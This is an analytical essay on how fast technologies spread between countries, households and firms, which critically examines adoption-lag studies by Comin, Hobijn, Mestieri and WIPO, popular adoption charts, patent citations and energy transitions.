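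A lag of a few months does not prove that the controls have failed, because without them Chinese companies might have been level with the Americans, or even ahead. Companies also need chips after training to answer customers' requests, so a shortage could limit how many people use a Chinese company's service even if its model is nearly as good.

### American firms that use Chinese models

Open-weight models let firms use and adapt technology developed abroad without buying anything from the developer. Some American companies now do this with Chinese models. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said his company relied on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

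A company that only sends requests to such a model can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code, but one that has trained its own product on top of the model would probably find it hard to replace.

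## Adoption lags over two centuries and whether they show acceleration

Individual examples can support almost any view of whether technology now spreads faster. Japanese smiths copied muskets about two years after they first handled them in the 1540s, while 655 million people still had no electricity in 2024, more than 140 years after Edison's first power stations. To find a trend, researchers need to measure many technologies in the same way. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Two later studies covered more technologies and found the same trend. New technologies probably reach countries sooner than they used to, but the evidence for a sudden jump in speed since 1990 is weak.

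### How a curve reveals an arrival date

Comin and Hobijn had to estimate when each technology reached each country, because they had no list of arrival dates. They used annual figures for use, such as the tonnage of steamships, the number of cars or the output of power stations, and inferred each date from the early surge in use and the slowdown that follows it.

They explain this pattern by treating a technology as a series of improved versions. When a country has only a few versions, each new one adds a lot to what people can do with the technology. When it has many, one more makes little difference. After allowing for national income and a steady long-run trend, the logarithm of use therefore follows this term:

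$$c\,\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

As before, the bracket holds the years since arrival: the current year *t*, less the year of invention *τ* and the adoption lag *D*. The term adds roughly the constant *c*, divided by that number, to annual growth. If *g* is this extra growth, rearranging gives the lag:

$$D = t - \tau - \frac{c}{g}$$

Suppose a hypothetical technology was invented in 1880 and *c* is 1. In one country in 1950, its use is growing 10 percentage points a year faster than the long-run trend, which implies that it arrived ten years earlier, in 1940. In another country that year, the extra growth is only 2 points, which implies that it arrived 50 years earlier, in 1900. The adoption lags are therefore 60 and 20 years, respectively. How much of the technology each country uses does not affect the calculation.

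Comin and Hobijn fitted each country's whole series, not just one year. They estimated *c* and the long-run trend from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and then applied both to every other country, so only the level of use and the arrival date could differ.

For steam and motor ships, with invention dated to an American patent of 1788, this method gives estimated arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Mitsubishi was running steamships between Yokohama and Shanghai by 1875, so the Japanese date is clearly not the date of first use. An estimated lag can therefore be decades longer than the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Japan also lost nearly all its merchant fleet in the Second World War, a drop that a smooth curve cannot fit. The model accounts for 14% of the variation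 in Japanese shipping, compared with about 95% for the United States and Argentina.

Comin and Hobijn tested the procedure by generating artificial data on computers from their own model and then estimating the lags. The estimates were off by about two weeks on average. This shows that the calculation works if the model is true and the data begin at the invention, but real data often begin much later.

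### Shorter lags for newer technologies

The 15 technologies range from steamships, railways and telegraphs to mobile phones, the internet and MRI scanners, and the data run from 1820 to 2003. The average lag is 45 years in the published article and 47 in an earlier version (Comin and Hobijn 2008), which is the source of the detailed figures here. The average lag was 118 years for steam and motor ships, 54 for telephones and 8 for the internet. Differences between technologies account for at least 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for at least 18%, so lags depended more on the technology than on the country.

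On average, adoption lags were 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn concluded that adoption had been speeding up long before the digital revolution or post-war globalisation, the two usual explanations for fast diffusion today.

They added that the trend "cannot go on forever". A straight line with that slope, drawn through the middle of their data, reaches a lag of zero for technologies invented in about 2005. Later studies avoid this problem by measuring the decline as a percentage, so that lags shrink without reaching zero.

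The lags also changed differently in different regions. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had steamship lags about 80 years longer than those of most rich countries, but their lags for computers, mobile phones and the internet were within about two years of those countries' lags. Latin America, by contrast, adopted most technologies invented before 1950 slightly faster than the world average and newer ones slightly more slowly. In sub-Saharan Africa, the lag for steamships was 24 years longer than average, although only three countries there had usable data. For computers, mobile phones and the internet, it was at most two years longer.

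In the model, each extra year of adoption lag lowers a country's income per person by about 2%. From this, Comin and Hobijn estimated that differences in lags explain at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries. Much of the income difference remained unexplained, partly because the calculation ignored how much each country used a technology after it arrived.

### Earlier arrival but less intensive use

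Comin and Mestieri extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and added a measure of how intensively countries used them. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest. The table shows what their fitted trends imply for technologies invented in three years.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
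|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was 0.76% shorter in Western countries and 1.06% shorter elsewhere, so the gap in arrival between the two groups shrank from about 42 years to about three. Relative to Western countries, however, non-Western countries used newer technologies less intensively than older ones, with relative intensity falling by 0.5% for each later year of invention.

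Comin and Mestieri simulated how these two trends would have affected incomes. In the simulation, the ratio of Western to non-Western income per person grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual ratio grew by a factor of 3.9, so they say technology accounts for about 75% of the widening. If we compare the percentage increases instead, 195% and 290%, the share is about two-thirds.

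In the simulation, late arrival explains about half of the nineteenth-century income divergence. In the twentieth century, adoption lags were converging, which alone would have helped poor countries catch up, but the growing gap in intensity of use outweighed this. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. These results assume that the 25 technologies are typical of all others, and do not explain why poor countries use technology less.

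Poor countries' lower incomes explain only a small part of the decline in relative intensity. The basic version of the model assumes that a 10% rise in income raises demand for a technology by 10%. If demand rises faster than that, the estimates will count some of the effect of poverty as a problem with technology. In the long records of the United States, Britain and France, Comin and Mestieri found that a 10% rise in income went with a rise in use of about 16 to 20%. When they put these figures into the model, relative intensity still fell by 0.44% a year, instead of 0.5%.

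They also tested their assumption that *c* is the same in every country. When they let it vary, they could not reject a common value for 94% of the estimates. In an earlier test by Comin and Hobijn, which Comin and Mestieri describe in their survey of the field, the figure was 69%. Failing to reject a common value is weak support for the assumption when the data are noisy. The stronger support is that the lags estimated with and without a common *c* were highly correlated, and that both trends remained when *c* varied.

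The timing of the divergence in use is less certain. Most of the gap might have opened suddenly around 1860 instead of growing steadily. Comin and Mestieri found that a gradual change fitted the data slightly better, but they had few technologies from before 1860 to judge from.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by 4% a year, which would halve them in about 17 years. They shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This can be consistent with the finding on intensity. Late adopters are still in their early surge when use in the leading countries has begun to level off, so the gap narrows for a while, but it can still settle at a wider level than it did for an older technology. The faster narrowing for newer technologies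 may also partly reflect their ages, since the data cover them mainly during their years of fastest growth.

### From spindles to 4G

Fink and colleagues brought the number of technologies to 31 in their 2026 paper for WIPO. They added solar power, wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. The average lag was 41 years. The table compares some of their estimates with the lag that their overall trend predicts for a technology invented in the same year.

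| Technology | Year of invention used | Average estimated lag | Lag on the overall trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 122 years |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 75 years | 73 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 42 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 39 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 38 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 18 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 14 years |
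| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 13 years |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 years | 10 years |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 years | 10 years |

The trend is a fall of 1.11% per year of invention. Written as a formula, the predicted lag is:

$$D = 77.5\,e^{-0.0111(\tau - 1820)}$$

The lag halves for every 62 years between inventions (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by 0.0111). It falls from about 78 years for a technology invented in 1820 to 39 years for one invented in 1882. The lag halves about every 57 years in developing countries and about every 102 years in advanced economies, so lags in the two groups have been converging, as Comin and Mestieri also found.

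According to the paper's abstract, adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but the paper's table does not support the 15-year figure. The only technologies in the table from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years and an average of about 5 years across the countries in the two samples. The 13 technologies invented from 1950 onwards have an average lag of about 17 years, so the 15-year figure may be for technologies invented after 1950. The discrepancy does not affect the trend of 1.11%.

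The press release for WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) describes technologies as spreading "at unprecedented pace". In the report's foreword, WIPO contrasts the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide, with ChatGPT's quick rise to 100 million users. The comparison is poor because it sets the time a technology took to reach different countries against the number of people who tried one product.

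### Countries that had no time to appear

The most serious objection to the trend is truncation. Data on a recent technology end before late adopters take it up, so the average lag covers only the early ones. Suppose a technology reaches five countries 2, 5, 15, 40 and 80 years after its invention. The average lag is about 28 years. If the data end 14 years after the invention, as they do for 4G, they will include only the first two countries, and the average will be 3.5 years. The lag will seem to have fallen by almost nine-tenths, even though the technology is spreading no faster than before.

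Comin and Hobijn's method makes this bias worse by including only countries with more than ten annual observations. Their data ended in 2003, so a country needed internet figures by about 1993, ten years after the invention date they chose, which excluded countries that went online later. Only 60 of the 166 countries qualified, and the slowest of them had an estimated lag of 11 years. For mobile phones, the rule allowed a lag of at most about 20 years, and the slowest countries had a lag of about that length.

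The estimates for mobile networks show the same pattern. Fink and colleagues' figures for 4G run from 2012 to 2023, so a country with more than ten observations must have started by 2013, four years after 4G's commercial launch. The slowest countries in their results have a lag of 4 years. For 3G, requiring more than ten observations would allow a lag of at most 12 years, and the slowest countries have a lag of 12. Fink and colleagues based their procedure closely on the earlier studies, so they may well have used the same rule. They made no correction for truncation.

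Truncation cannot explain the whole trend, because lags also fell among technologies invented before 1925, which had at least 75 years to spread before the data ended. Fink and colleagues estimate that lags fell from nearly 120 years for spindles and steamships to about 50 for telephones and electricity, and then to about 40 for technologies invented from 1903 to 1912, including aircraft and combine harvesters. Even the slowest countries had combine harvesters by about 1967, long before the data ended.

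The true lag for the internet cannot be very long either. Every African country had a permanent internet connection by the end of 2000, 17 years after the invention date these studies use. Adding the missing countries would raise the average lag above 6 years, but the average would still be far shorter than the roughly 50 years for telephones and electricity.

Missing data can also hide acceleration. Poor countries tended to adopt older technologies slowly, but they often have no usable figures for them. Comin and Hobijn noted that this makes poor countries' average lags look too short. It should also make older technologies seem to have spread faster than they did. Comin and Hobijn found the same trend after accounting for which countries were in each technology's sample, so this bias is probably not large.

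### Estimates that match the start of the data

The first year of data can also distort an estimate, because the formula does not allow a technology to arrive after its first recorded use. Many of Fink and colleagues' estimates fall at or very near that limit.

| Technology | Year of invention used | First year of data | Years between them | Median estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 1973 | 2010 | 37 | 37 years |
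| 2G | 1991 | 2000 | 9 | 9 years |
| 3G | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | 7 years |
| 4G | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 3 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 1983 | 29 | 59 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 1979 | 1 | 25 years |

For electric cars and the three mobile networks, but not for solar and wind power, the median lag is almost the same as the gap between the invention date and the first year of data. If the 2G data had started in 1995, the estimated lag might well have been shorter. Lags seem to shrink from one mobile generation to the next, but this may largely reflect how soon after each launch the data begin.

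Tractors probably have the same problem. At least half of the 86 countries have an estimated lag of 69 years from the invention date of 1892, which puts the tractor's arrival in 1961, the first year of the United Nations' main series of farm statistics. The median lag for fertiliser, 51 years from 1910, also gives 1961. Farmers in many of these countries had certainly used tractors before then, so the estimated lags for some older technologies are probably too long. This would exaggerate the later improvement.

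### The estimates that researchers threw out

All three studies discarded a large share of their estimates. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs (65%), Comin and Mestieri kept about 65%, and Fink and colleagues kept 1,275 of 2,233 (57%). Most of the rejected estimates were impossible because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. The researchers also dropped estimates that were too imprecise.

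Comin and Hobijn give three reasons for the impossible dates. Some series are too noisy to show a curve. In others, growth speeds up instead of slowing down, as happened in some African countries around decolonisation or civil wars. Some series begin so long after a technology arrived that only the flat part of the curve is left.

The rule can discard an arrival date that is too early, but it keeps dates that are too late. In the second country of the earlier example, the technology arrived in 1900, 20 years after its invention, and the correct figure for extra growth in 1950 is 2 points a year. If bad data lower this to 1 point, the formula gives an arrival date of 1850, 30 years before the invention, and the researcher discards the estimate. If bad data raise it to 4 points, the arrival date becomes 1925 and the lag 45 years, which looks reasonable, so the researcher keeps the estimate.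 The average lag of the remaining estimates will therefore be too long.

The rejected estimates are mostly for older technologies. Fink and colleagues rejected 90 of 139 estimates for telephones, 61 of 121 for cars and 97 of 117 for fertiliser, but only 2 of 73 for mobile phones and 1 of 64 for personal computers. Rejecting them could have made old lags look longer while leaving recent ones almost unchanged. It is unclear how much of the trend this explains, because the bias from missing data on poor countries works in the opposite direction.

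Comin and Hobijn reported that their results barely changed when they put the imprecise estimates back in. This check is only partial, because it added just 45 estimates. Nearly 400 others were impossible and can't be sensibly averaged. A better check would be to compare the estimates with historical records of first use. The few dates above suggest that the estimates would often be too late. For example, telephone exchanges opened in India six years after Bell patented the telephone, while the average estimated lag for telephones is about 50 years.

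### When was the electric car invented?

Every lag also depends on the date chosen for the invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to 1973, when General Motors showed a prototype at a conference on low-pollution vehicles. But electric cars were common in American cities around 1900. Counting from 1900 would raise the average lag from 37 years to about 110. Counting from the first mass-market models with modern batteries, around 2010, would reduce it to almost nothing.

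The studies also measure lags from different stages of development for different technologies. They date the mobile phone from the first call on a portable handset in 1973, a decade before Americans could buy one, and solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954. But they date 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launches, after years of development. If they dated solar power from when it became a commercial product, its lag would be much shorter than 56 years.

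Changing a technology's invention date matters most when its lag is short. Dating the invention of 4G ten years earlier would raise its lag from 2 years to 12, a sixfold increase. The same change would lengthen the lag for spindles by less than 10%. Because the trend is in percentages, the invention dates of the newest technologies can strongly affect it.

It is also debatable whether 4G is a new technology. Operators put 4G equipment on masts they already had and sold the service to customers who already owned phones. In Comin and Hobijn's model, 4G could reasonably count as another improved version of the mobile phone, just as a better tractor is still a tractor.

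Despite these doubts, the slow technologies show that not everything now spreads quickly. Solar power's estimated lag is three times what the trend predicts, and electric cars and wind power also took longer than predicted. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, government support and how easily a technology can expand may explain the difference.

Leaving out computers, mobile phones, the internet and the mobile networks, the other seven technologies invented since 1950 have an average lag of about 25 years, still less than half the 58-year average for the 18 technologies invented before 1950. But three of the seven are transplants and heart surgery, which have usable estimates for only 16 to 24 countries each, so this comparison is weak evidence about the poorest countries.

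### The jump after 1990

Fink and colleagues also estimated separate trends for technologies invented before and after 1990. Lags fell by 0.92% per year of invention in the earlier period and by 5.7% in the later one, a rate that would halve them every 12 years. Comin and Hobijn had found no such acceleration around 1950, so this would be an important finding if it held up.

The later trend comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of one service launched over 18 years. Their data also have the truncation and late-start problems described above. The regression uses the logarithm of the lag, which is undefined for lags of zero or less, so it leaves out some of the fastest adopters. Only 12 of the 90 observations are for advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues urge caution about those figures for that reason. The same caution should apply to the whole comparison, since a trend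 fitted to three related technologies is weak evidence about inventions in general.

These figures also count everyone living within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Coverage stops growing once a network reaches almost everyone, and the formula then gives an arrival date far in the past. This may help explain why Fink and colleagues had to reject 87 of 110 estimates for 2G.

Estimates of intensity of use depend even more on what is counted. Fink and colleagues found that the long divergence between rich and poor countries had reversed for technologies invented after 1990. Intensity of use in developing economies was 110% of the level in advanced economies for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. They call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging.

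In Fink and colleagues' own estimates for older digital technologies, which count users or machines, relative intensity was only about 43% for mobile phones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers. Some of these data are probably too old to include much of the growth of mobile phones in Africa, so current figures would be higher. But the sharp change between these technologies and the mobile networks coincides with the switch from counting users to counting people within range. The finding that poor countries have started to catch up in use therefore depends on treating everyone who lives near a mast as a user.

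## Other measures of speed, from household appliances to rival firms

The cross-country evidence for faster diffusion relies on arrival dates that researchers inferred from curves. Other studies measure diffusion directly, such as by how many American homes had a refrigerator or how soon a new product had competitors. Most of these also show that diffusion sped up during the twentieth century. In the best study of household goods, however, rising incomes, population changes and new types of product explain nearly all of the speed-up. Energy technologies still spread slowly, and good business methods may now take longer to pass from leading firms to the rest.

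### The household chart

A popular chart plots the share of American households that had each of several dozen technologies, from the telephone to the tablet computer. The curves for newer technologies are mostly steeper. The World Economic Forum's *A brief history of technology* uses the chart to argue that adoption is speeding up, and notes that tablets went from almost no homes to half in about five years. According to Tech Brew's *Tech adoption rates keep getting steeper* (2019), the car took 74 years to go from 10% to 90% of homes, the telephone took 66 and colour television took 19.

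The data come from Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), which combines about 16 sources. The sources include studies of container shipping and central banks, so some of the series are probably unrelated to households.

The result also depends on which part of each curve one measures. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) gives the speed at which 15 products spread through American homes. The figures below convert ten of those speeds into years.

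| Product | Launch year used | Years from launch to 10% of homes | Years from 10% to 50% | Typical price above $1,000 (2015 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1898 | 17 | 11 | Yes |
| Washing machine | 1904 | 26 | 35 | Yes |
| Dishwasher | 1912 | 50 | 35 | Yes |
| Refrigerator | 1918 | 13 | 11 | Yes |
| Video recorder | 1965 | 19 | 5 | Yes |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 11 | 14 | Yes |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 11 | 7 | Yes |
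| Internet | 1989 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Tablet | 1994 | 8 | 10 | No |
| DVD player | 1997 | 3 | 4 | No |

The car went from 10% to 50% of homes slightly faster than the personal computer did. If Tech Brew's 74 years is right, the car took more than 60 of those years to go from 50% to 90%. The table also shows tablets taking 18 years to reach half of homes, compared with the Forum's five, because Woo and Magee count from 1994. The Forum presumably counts from Apple's iPad in 2010.

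Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted trends to an earlier version of the chart. The time a technology took to reach 70% of homes fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, but the time to reach 10% showed no clear trend. On these figures, the speedup came after a technology had reached its first 10% of homes.

Even the 70% trend is probably too steep, because it has the same truncation problem as the cross-country studies. Epoch AI used only technologies that had reached 70% of homes, and the data ended in 2005. A product launched in 1975 could appear only if it reached that level within 30 years, while one launched in 1900 had more than a century. The chart also leaves out many products that stalled. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, by the American technology think tank ITIF, lists home robots, fitness trackers, 3D printers and virtual-reality goggles as products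 that were far from reaching half of homes in 2019. By contrast, radio went from 10% of American homes in 1925 to 68% a decade later.

### Fifty million users

According to another popular statistic, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television took 13 and the internet took four. *The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) traced these numbers to a chart that the bank Morgan Stanley published in 1997. The US Department of Commerce put them into a sentence the next year, and politicians, consultants and academics repeated it. By 2000 a financial newsletter was giving the same three numbers for Asia.

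The chart shows radio starting in 1922 and reaching about 50 million users in 1960, which would mean that only 28% of Americans used a radio by then. Hannemyr could not explain this low figure. The chart most likely counted households for radio and television but individuals for the internet. The United States had about 53 million households in 1960, and nearly all of them had a radio.

Hannemyr recalculated the figures for individual Americans by multiplying the number of households with each technology by the average household size. He counted radio from the first commercial station, television from the start of post-war production, and the internet from the first commercial providers. In the table below, the years to 50 million users come from drawing straight lines between his five-yearly figures, and the last column is his user numbers divided by the American population.

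| Medium | Popular claim | Start date in the claim | Hannemyr's start date | Years to 50 million from his date | Share of Americans after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 38 years | 1922 | 1920 | 9 | 46% |
| Television | 13 years | 1950 | 1945 | 8 | 48% |
| Internet | 4 years | 1993 | 1989 | 8 | 28% |

The internet's apparent lead over radio and television disappears. Much of it came from the Department of Commerce's decision to count from 1993, when the Mosaic web browser was released. Both counts reach 50 million in about 1997, although the Department compared internet users worldwide with American radio listeners.

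Population growth also makes newer technologies seem to spread faster. Fifty million people were about 41% of Americans when radio reached that number, but only about 18% in 1997. As a share of the population, the internet spread more slowly than radio or television had. Hannemyr's method probably overstates how fast the internet spread, because it counts everyone in a connected home as a user. The telephone still appears very slow, at about 43 years.

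Corrections of this kind have had little effect. Hannemyr later found an academic article that cited his paper as proof that the internet had spread faster than earlier media. Mary Meeker, who co-wrote the Morgan Stanley report, used the word "unprecedented" 51 times in a 2025 presentation on AI, according to Semafor's *'Queen of the internet' sees unprecedented shift to AI* (2025). ChatGPT did grow very fast, but comparing its worldwide users with older American totals repeats the mistake of the 1990s.

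### Cheaper goods and richer households

Early appliances spread slowly partly because few people could afford them. The Dallas Fed's *Time Well Spent* (1997) divides each product's price by the average hourly manufacturing wage to show how long a worker had to work to buy it. The price of a refrigerator equaled 3,162 hours of wages in 1916, 333 in 1958 and 68 in 1997. The price of a washing machine fell from 553 hours of wages in 1911 to 26 in 1997.

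Woo and Magee found that products costing more than $1,000 reached 10% of homes at less than half the speed of cheaper ones, after allowing for how quickly the underlying technology improved. But all five of the cheaper products in their study went on sale in 1983 or later, so the effect of low prices is hard to separate from that of other changes over time.

Comparing only the expensive products avoids this problem. The six launched before the Second World War took an average of 21 years to go from 10% to 50% of homes, while the four launched between 1965 and 1983 took nine years. The cheaper products took about six years. Price therefore accounts for some of the difference between old and new products, but most of it remains. The groups are small and include only products that eventually succeeded.

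Price also doesn't explain why people wanted some products more than others. In the mid-1950s a dishwasher cost less than half as many hours of work as a refrigerator, but most homes already had a refrigerator and fewer than 10% had a dishwasher.

The most careful test is *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000), which covers 31 electrical household goods in the United States between 1923 and 1996. It fits logistic curves to all of them together, estimating each product's ceiling as well as its speed. The average slope, which measures speed, was about 0.48 and rose by about 0.09 each decade. A product that reached 5% of homes in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980.

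Diffusion speed thus doubled in 34 years, growing by about 2% a year. But Van den Bulte found no trend in speed once he allowed for changes in purchasing power, unemployment, population and the mix of products. Purchasing power had risen steadily, while unemployment had gone up and down. The mix of products had changed partly because video recorders and personal computers, which came in competing standards from early on and spread faster than other goods, appeared only late in the period.

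The acceleration is still real, since families did take up new goods faster, but his finding does not support the World Economic Forum's suggestion that today's consumers are simply less afraid of new technology. It also implies that a product sold to people whose incomes are not growing may spread no faster than its predecessors. The main weakness is that advertising, consumer credit and many other things grew over the same decades as income, and a statistical model cannot separate their effects very well with only 31 products.

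Van den Bulte measured speed only after a product had reached 5% of homes. This may explain his odd finding that products needing a lot of new infrastructure, such as television and mobile phones, spread faster than others. By the time 5% of homes had a television, companies had already built many of the transmitters, and his measure leaves out the years they spent building them.

### How soon rivals entered

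Technology also spreads when other firms learn to make a new product. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long after a product's commercial launch in the United States competitors began to enter the market. For 46 major product innovations, the average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

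That is a huge fall, but the exact numbers are uncertain. The 46 products are spread over a century, leaving only a few for each period, so one or two with very long waits could have raised the early average a lot. Truncation may also have lowered the later average. A product launched in 1986 had been on sale for only 15 years when the study appeared, so a 33-year wait could not have been observed. But truncation cannot account for most of the change, because the later average of 3.4 years is far below even 15. Patents do not explain the early figure either, since an American patent then lasted 17 years.

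A later review, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), agrees that competitors now seem to respond faster, both by copying new products and by offering substitutes. It also warns that studies disagree about what counts as being first. A researcher can date a product from the technology behind it, its first sale or the point at which a real market developed. Agarwal and Gort's result could reflect quicker learning, larger markets or more firms with the money and skill to enter. It doesn't measure how fast customers adopted the products.

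### Patent citations

Researchers often use patent citations to track how technical knowledge spreads between countries. A patent lists earlier patents on related inventions, so a Japanese patent that cites an American one suggests that knowledge has passed from the United States to Japan. WIPO found that the time before a patent's first citation from abroad has halved in all fields of technology over the past 50 years. In 1988, international citations took 12% longer than domestic ones on average, but by 2020 the difference had almost disappeared.

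Patent citations are an imperfect guide to what inventors know. Patent examiners add many of them, so an inventor may never have heard of a patent that hers cites. Firms also keep much of their knowledge secret, and tacit knowledge does not appear in patents.

The time to first citation has an additional problem, because it depends on how many patents there are. Suppose foreign citations of a patent arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year. The average wait for the first one is then:

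$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

If a patent receives one foreign citation every five years on average, *λ* is 0.2 and the average wait is five years. If foreign inventors file twice as many patents, and each patent cites older ones as often as before, *λ* rises to 0.4 and the wait halves, although no inventor has learned anything sooner. Patent offices now receive several times as many applications as they did in the 1970s. The halving is therefore weaker evidence of faster learning than it appears, and it is unclear how much of it would remain after correcting for the number of patents.

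WIPO's other results suggest that people can find knowledge without being able to use it. Researchers in India take an average of 11 years to build on a new combination of technologies that originated there, while those in the United States take three. On average, a scientific article is first cited in a patent ten years after publication. None of these measures covers the step from patent to product, or from product to widespread use.

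### Slow energy transitions

Energy is the clearest exception to the idea that everything now spreads faster. Vaclav Smil, an energy historian, found that coal supplied 5% of the world's energy around 1840 and took about 60 years to reach half. Oil and natural gas, which came later, rose no faster. Arnulf Grübler, who studied energy and infrastructure such as railways, found that countries that start late often build new systems faster than the pioneers did but end up with less extensive ones. This resembles the cross-country finding that poorer countries now get technologies sooner but use them less.

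Clean energy technologies have typically taken decades to reach 1% of their market, according to WIPO. Nuclear power did so within 20 years in France, solar panels took more than half a century, and direct reduced iron, a method of making iron without a blast furnace, took 60 years. The main reason is that power stations and steelworks are expensive and last for decades. Their owners, like the American manufacturers who kept their steam engines, have little reason to scrap working equipment.

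However, an energy source can still spread quickly after a long wait for its first 1%. A source that doubles its share every three years takes about 20 years to go from 0.01% to 1%, but only 12 more to reach 16%. Critics of Smil, such as Benjamin Sovacool, point out that single countries have sometimes switched quickly when governments pushed hard, as France did with nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. These cases don't show up in world averages, which combine countries that start at different times.

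The evidence from farming is also mixed. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Once approved, modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of the cotton area in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because approvals were simpler there. Farmers could change quickly long before digital technology. Iowa's farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly in the 1930s, though Iowa was an unusually good place to grow it.

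### Leading firms and the rest

Some economists think the spread of technology between firms has slowed. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8% a year at the leading firms and 0.6% at the rest. They argued that the other firms were finding it harder to learn from the leaders.

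A widening gap can have other causes. If ordinary firms always use the methods leaders used ten years earlier, and leaders start to improve faster, the gap will grow for ten years even though knowledge spreads as fast as before. Measured productivity also depends on prices, so a firm that gains the power to charge more will look more productive even if its methods are no better. Researchers also select the leading 5% of firms anew each year, so its members can change.

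Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates reached a similar conclusion for the United States, though less directly. Since the 1980s, new firms have become rarer there, and large firms have taken a bigger share of sales and profits. Akcigit and Ates built a model of competition between leading firms and followers, and found that a slower flow of knowledge from leaders to followers was the single change that best reproduced all these trends. Nobody observed the flow itself, so their result depends on the model. Slower growth in the workforce, for example, could also explain why people start fewer firms.

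If knowledge does pass more slowly between firms, ordinary firms' lack of access to equipment is probably not the cause. Greenstein, in *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, found that the average American mainframe in use between 1968 and 1983 improved as quickly as the best one available and was never more than six or seven years behind it. Yet computers took much longer to raise users' productivity. This fits David's view that firms are slow to reorganise, though it doesn't show whether they have become slower. Similarly, large American firms use AI more than small ones do, although anyone can buy access to the same models.

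These findings do not necessarily contradict Agarwal and Gort's. The products they studied all date from before 1987, while the OECD study begins in 2001, so diffusion between firms may have sped up for most of a century and then slowed. The two studies also cover different firms. A company that enters a new market within three years of the pioneer is probably among the most capable in its industry, while the OECD's comparison group includes every firm outside the top 5%.

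## What the cases share and what accounts for faster diffusion

Technologies generally reach new countries sooner than they did two centuries ago. Over the same period, ships and messages became faster, more people went to school, incomes rose and trade grew, so it is hard to tell which of these changes sped up diffusion. Comparing the seven main cases narrows the possible causes a little.

| Technology | First use | Arrival on other continents | Local production there | Widespread use | Main obstacle |
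|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | About 1450, Mainz | Mexico City 1539, Goa 1556 | Lasting type foundry in Philadelphia, 1796 | Nineteenth century in the Middle East and East Asia | Few buyers where scribes or woodblocks served readers well |
| Matchlock musket | 1450–1500, Europe | Japan, about 1543 | Japan, about 1545 | Japan by the 1570s, New Zealand by the mid-1830s | Cost, and enemies on horseback |
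| Smallpox vaccination | 1796, England | Near Boston 1800, Bombay 1802 | At once, from arm to arm | Twentieth century | Keeping vaccine alive, then organising its use |
| Steam engines and cotton mills | 1712 and 1771, Britain | New Jersey 1755 (engine), Calcutta 1817 (mill) | Rhode Island 1790–91; much later in India | Britain still had 40% of spindles in 1911 | Expensive coal, and too many workers per machine |
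| Electricity | 1882, London and New York | The same year | Light bulbs in Japan from 1890 | American factories in the 1920s; 655 million people still without it in 2024 | Cost of lines, and old factories that still worked |
| Mobile phones | First call 1973, on sale 1983 | India 1995 | Most countries import them | Most adults in poor countries within about 20 years of the first networks | Electricity supply, then the price of smartphones |
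| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Within days | Mainly China | 62% of American adults by May 2026, far fewer in poor countries | Internet access, language and knowing what to use it for |

The time technologies took to reach new places did not fall steadily from case to case. Vaccination reached Bombay four years after Jenner published his method, while mobile phones reached India about twelve years after they went on sale in the United States. The fastest case is ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days, according to WIPO. WIPO contrasts this with around four decades for the telegraph and the car, but those figures are estimated averages, and the telephone had its first users in India after only six years.

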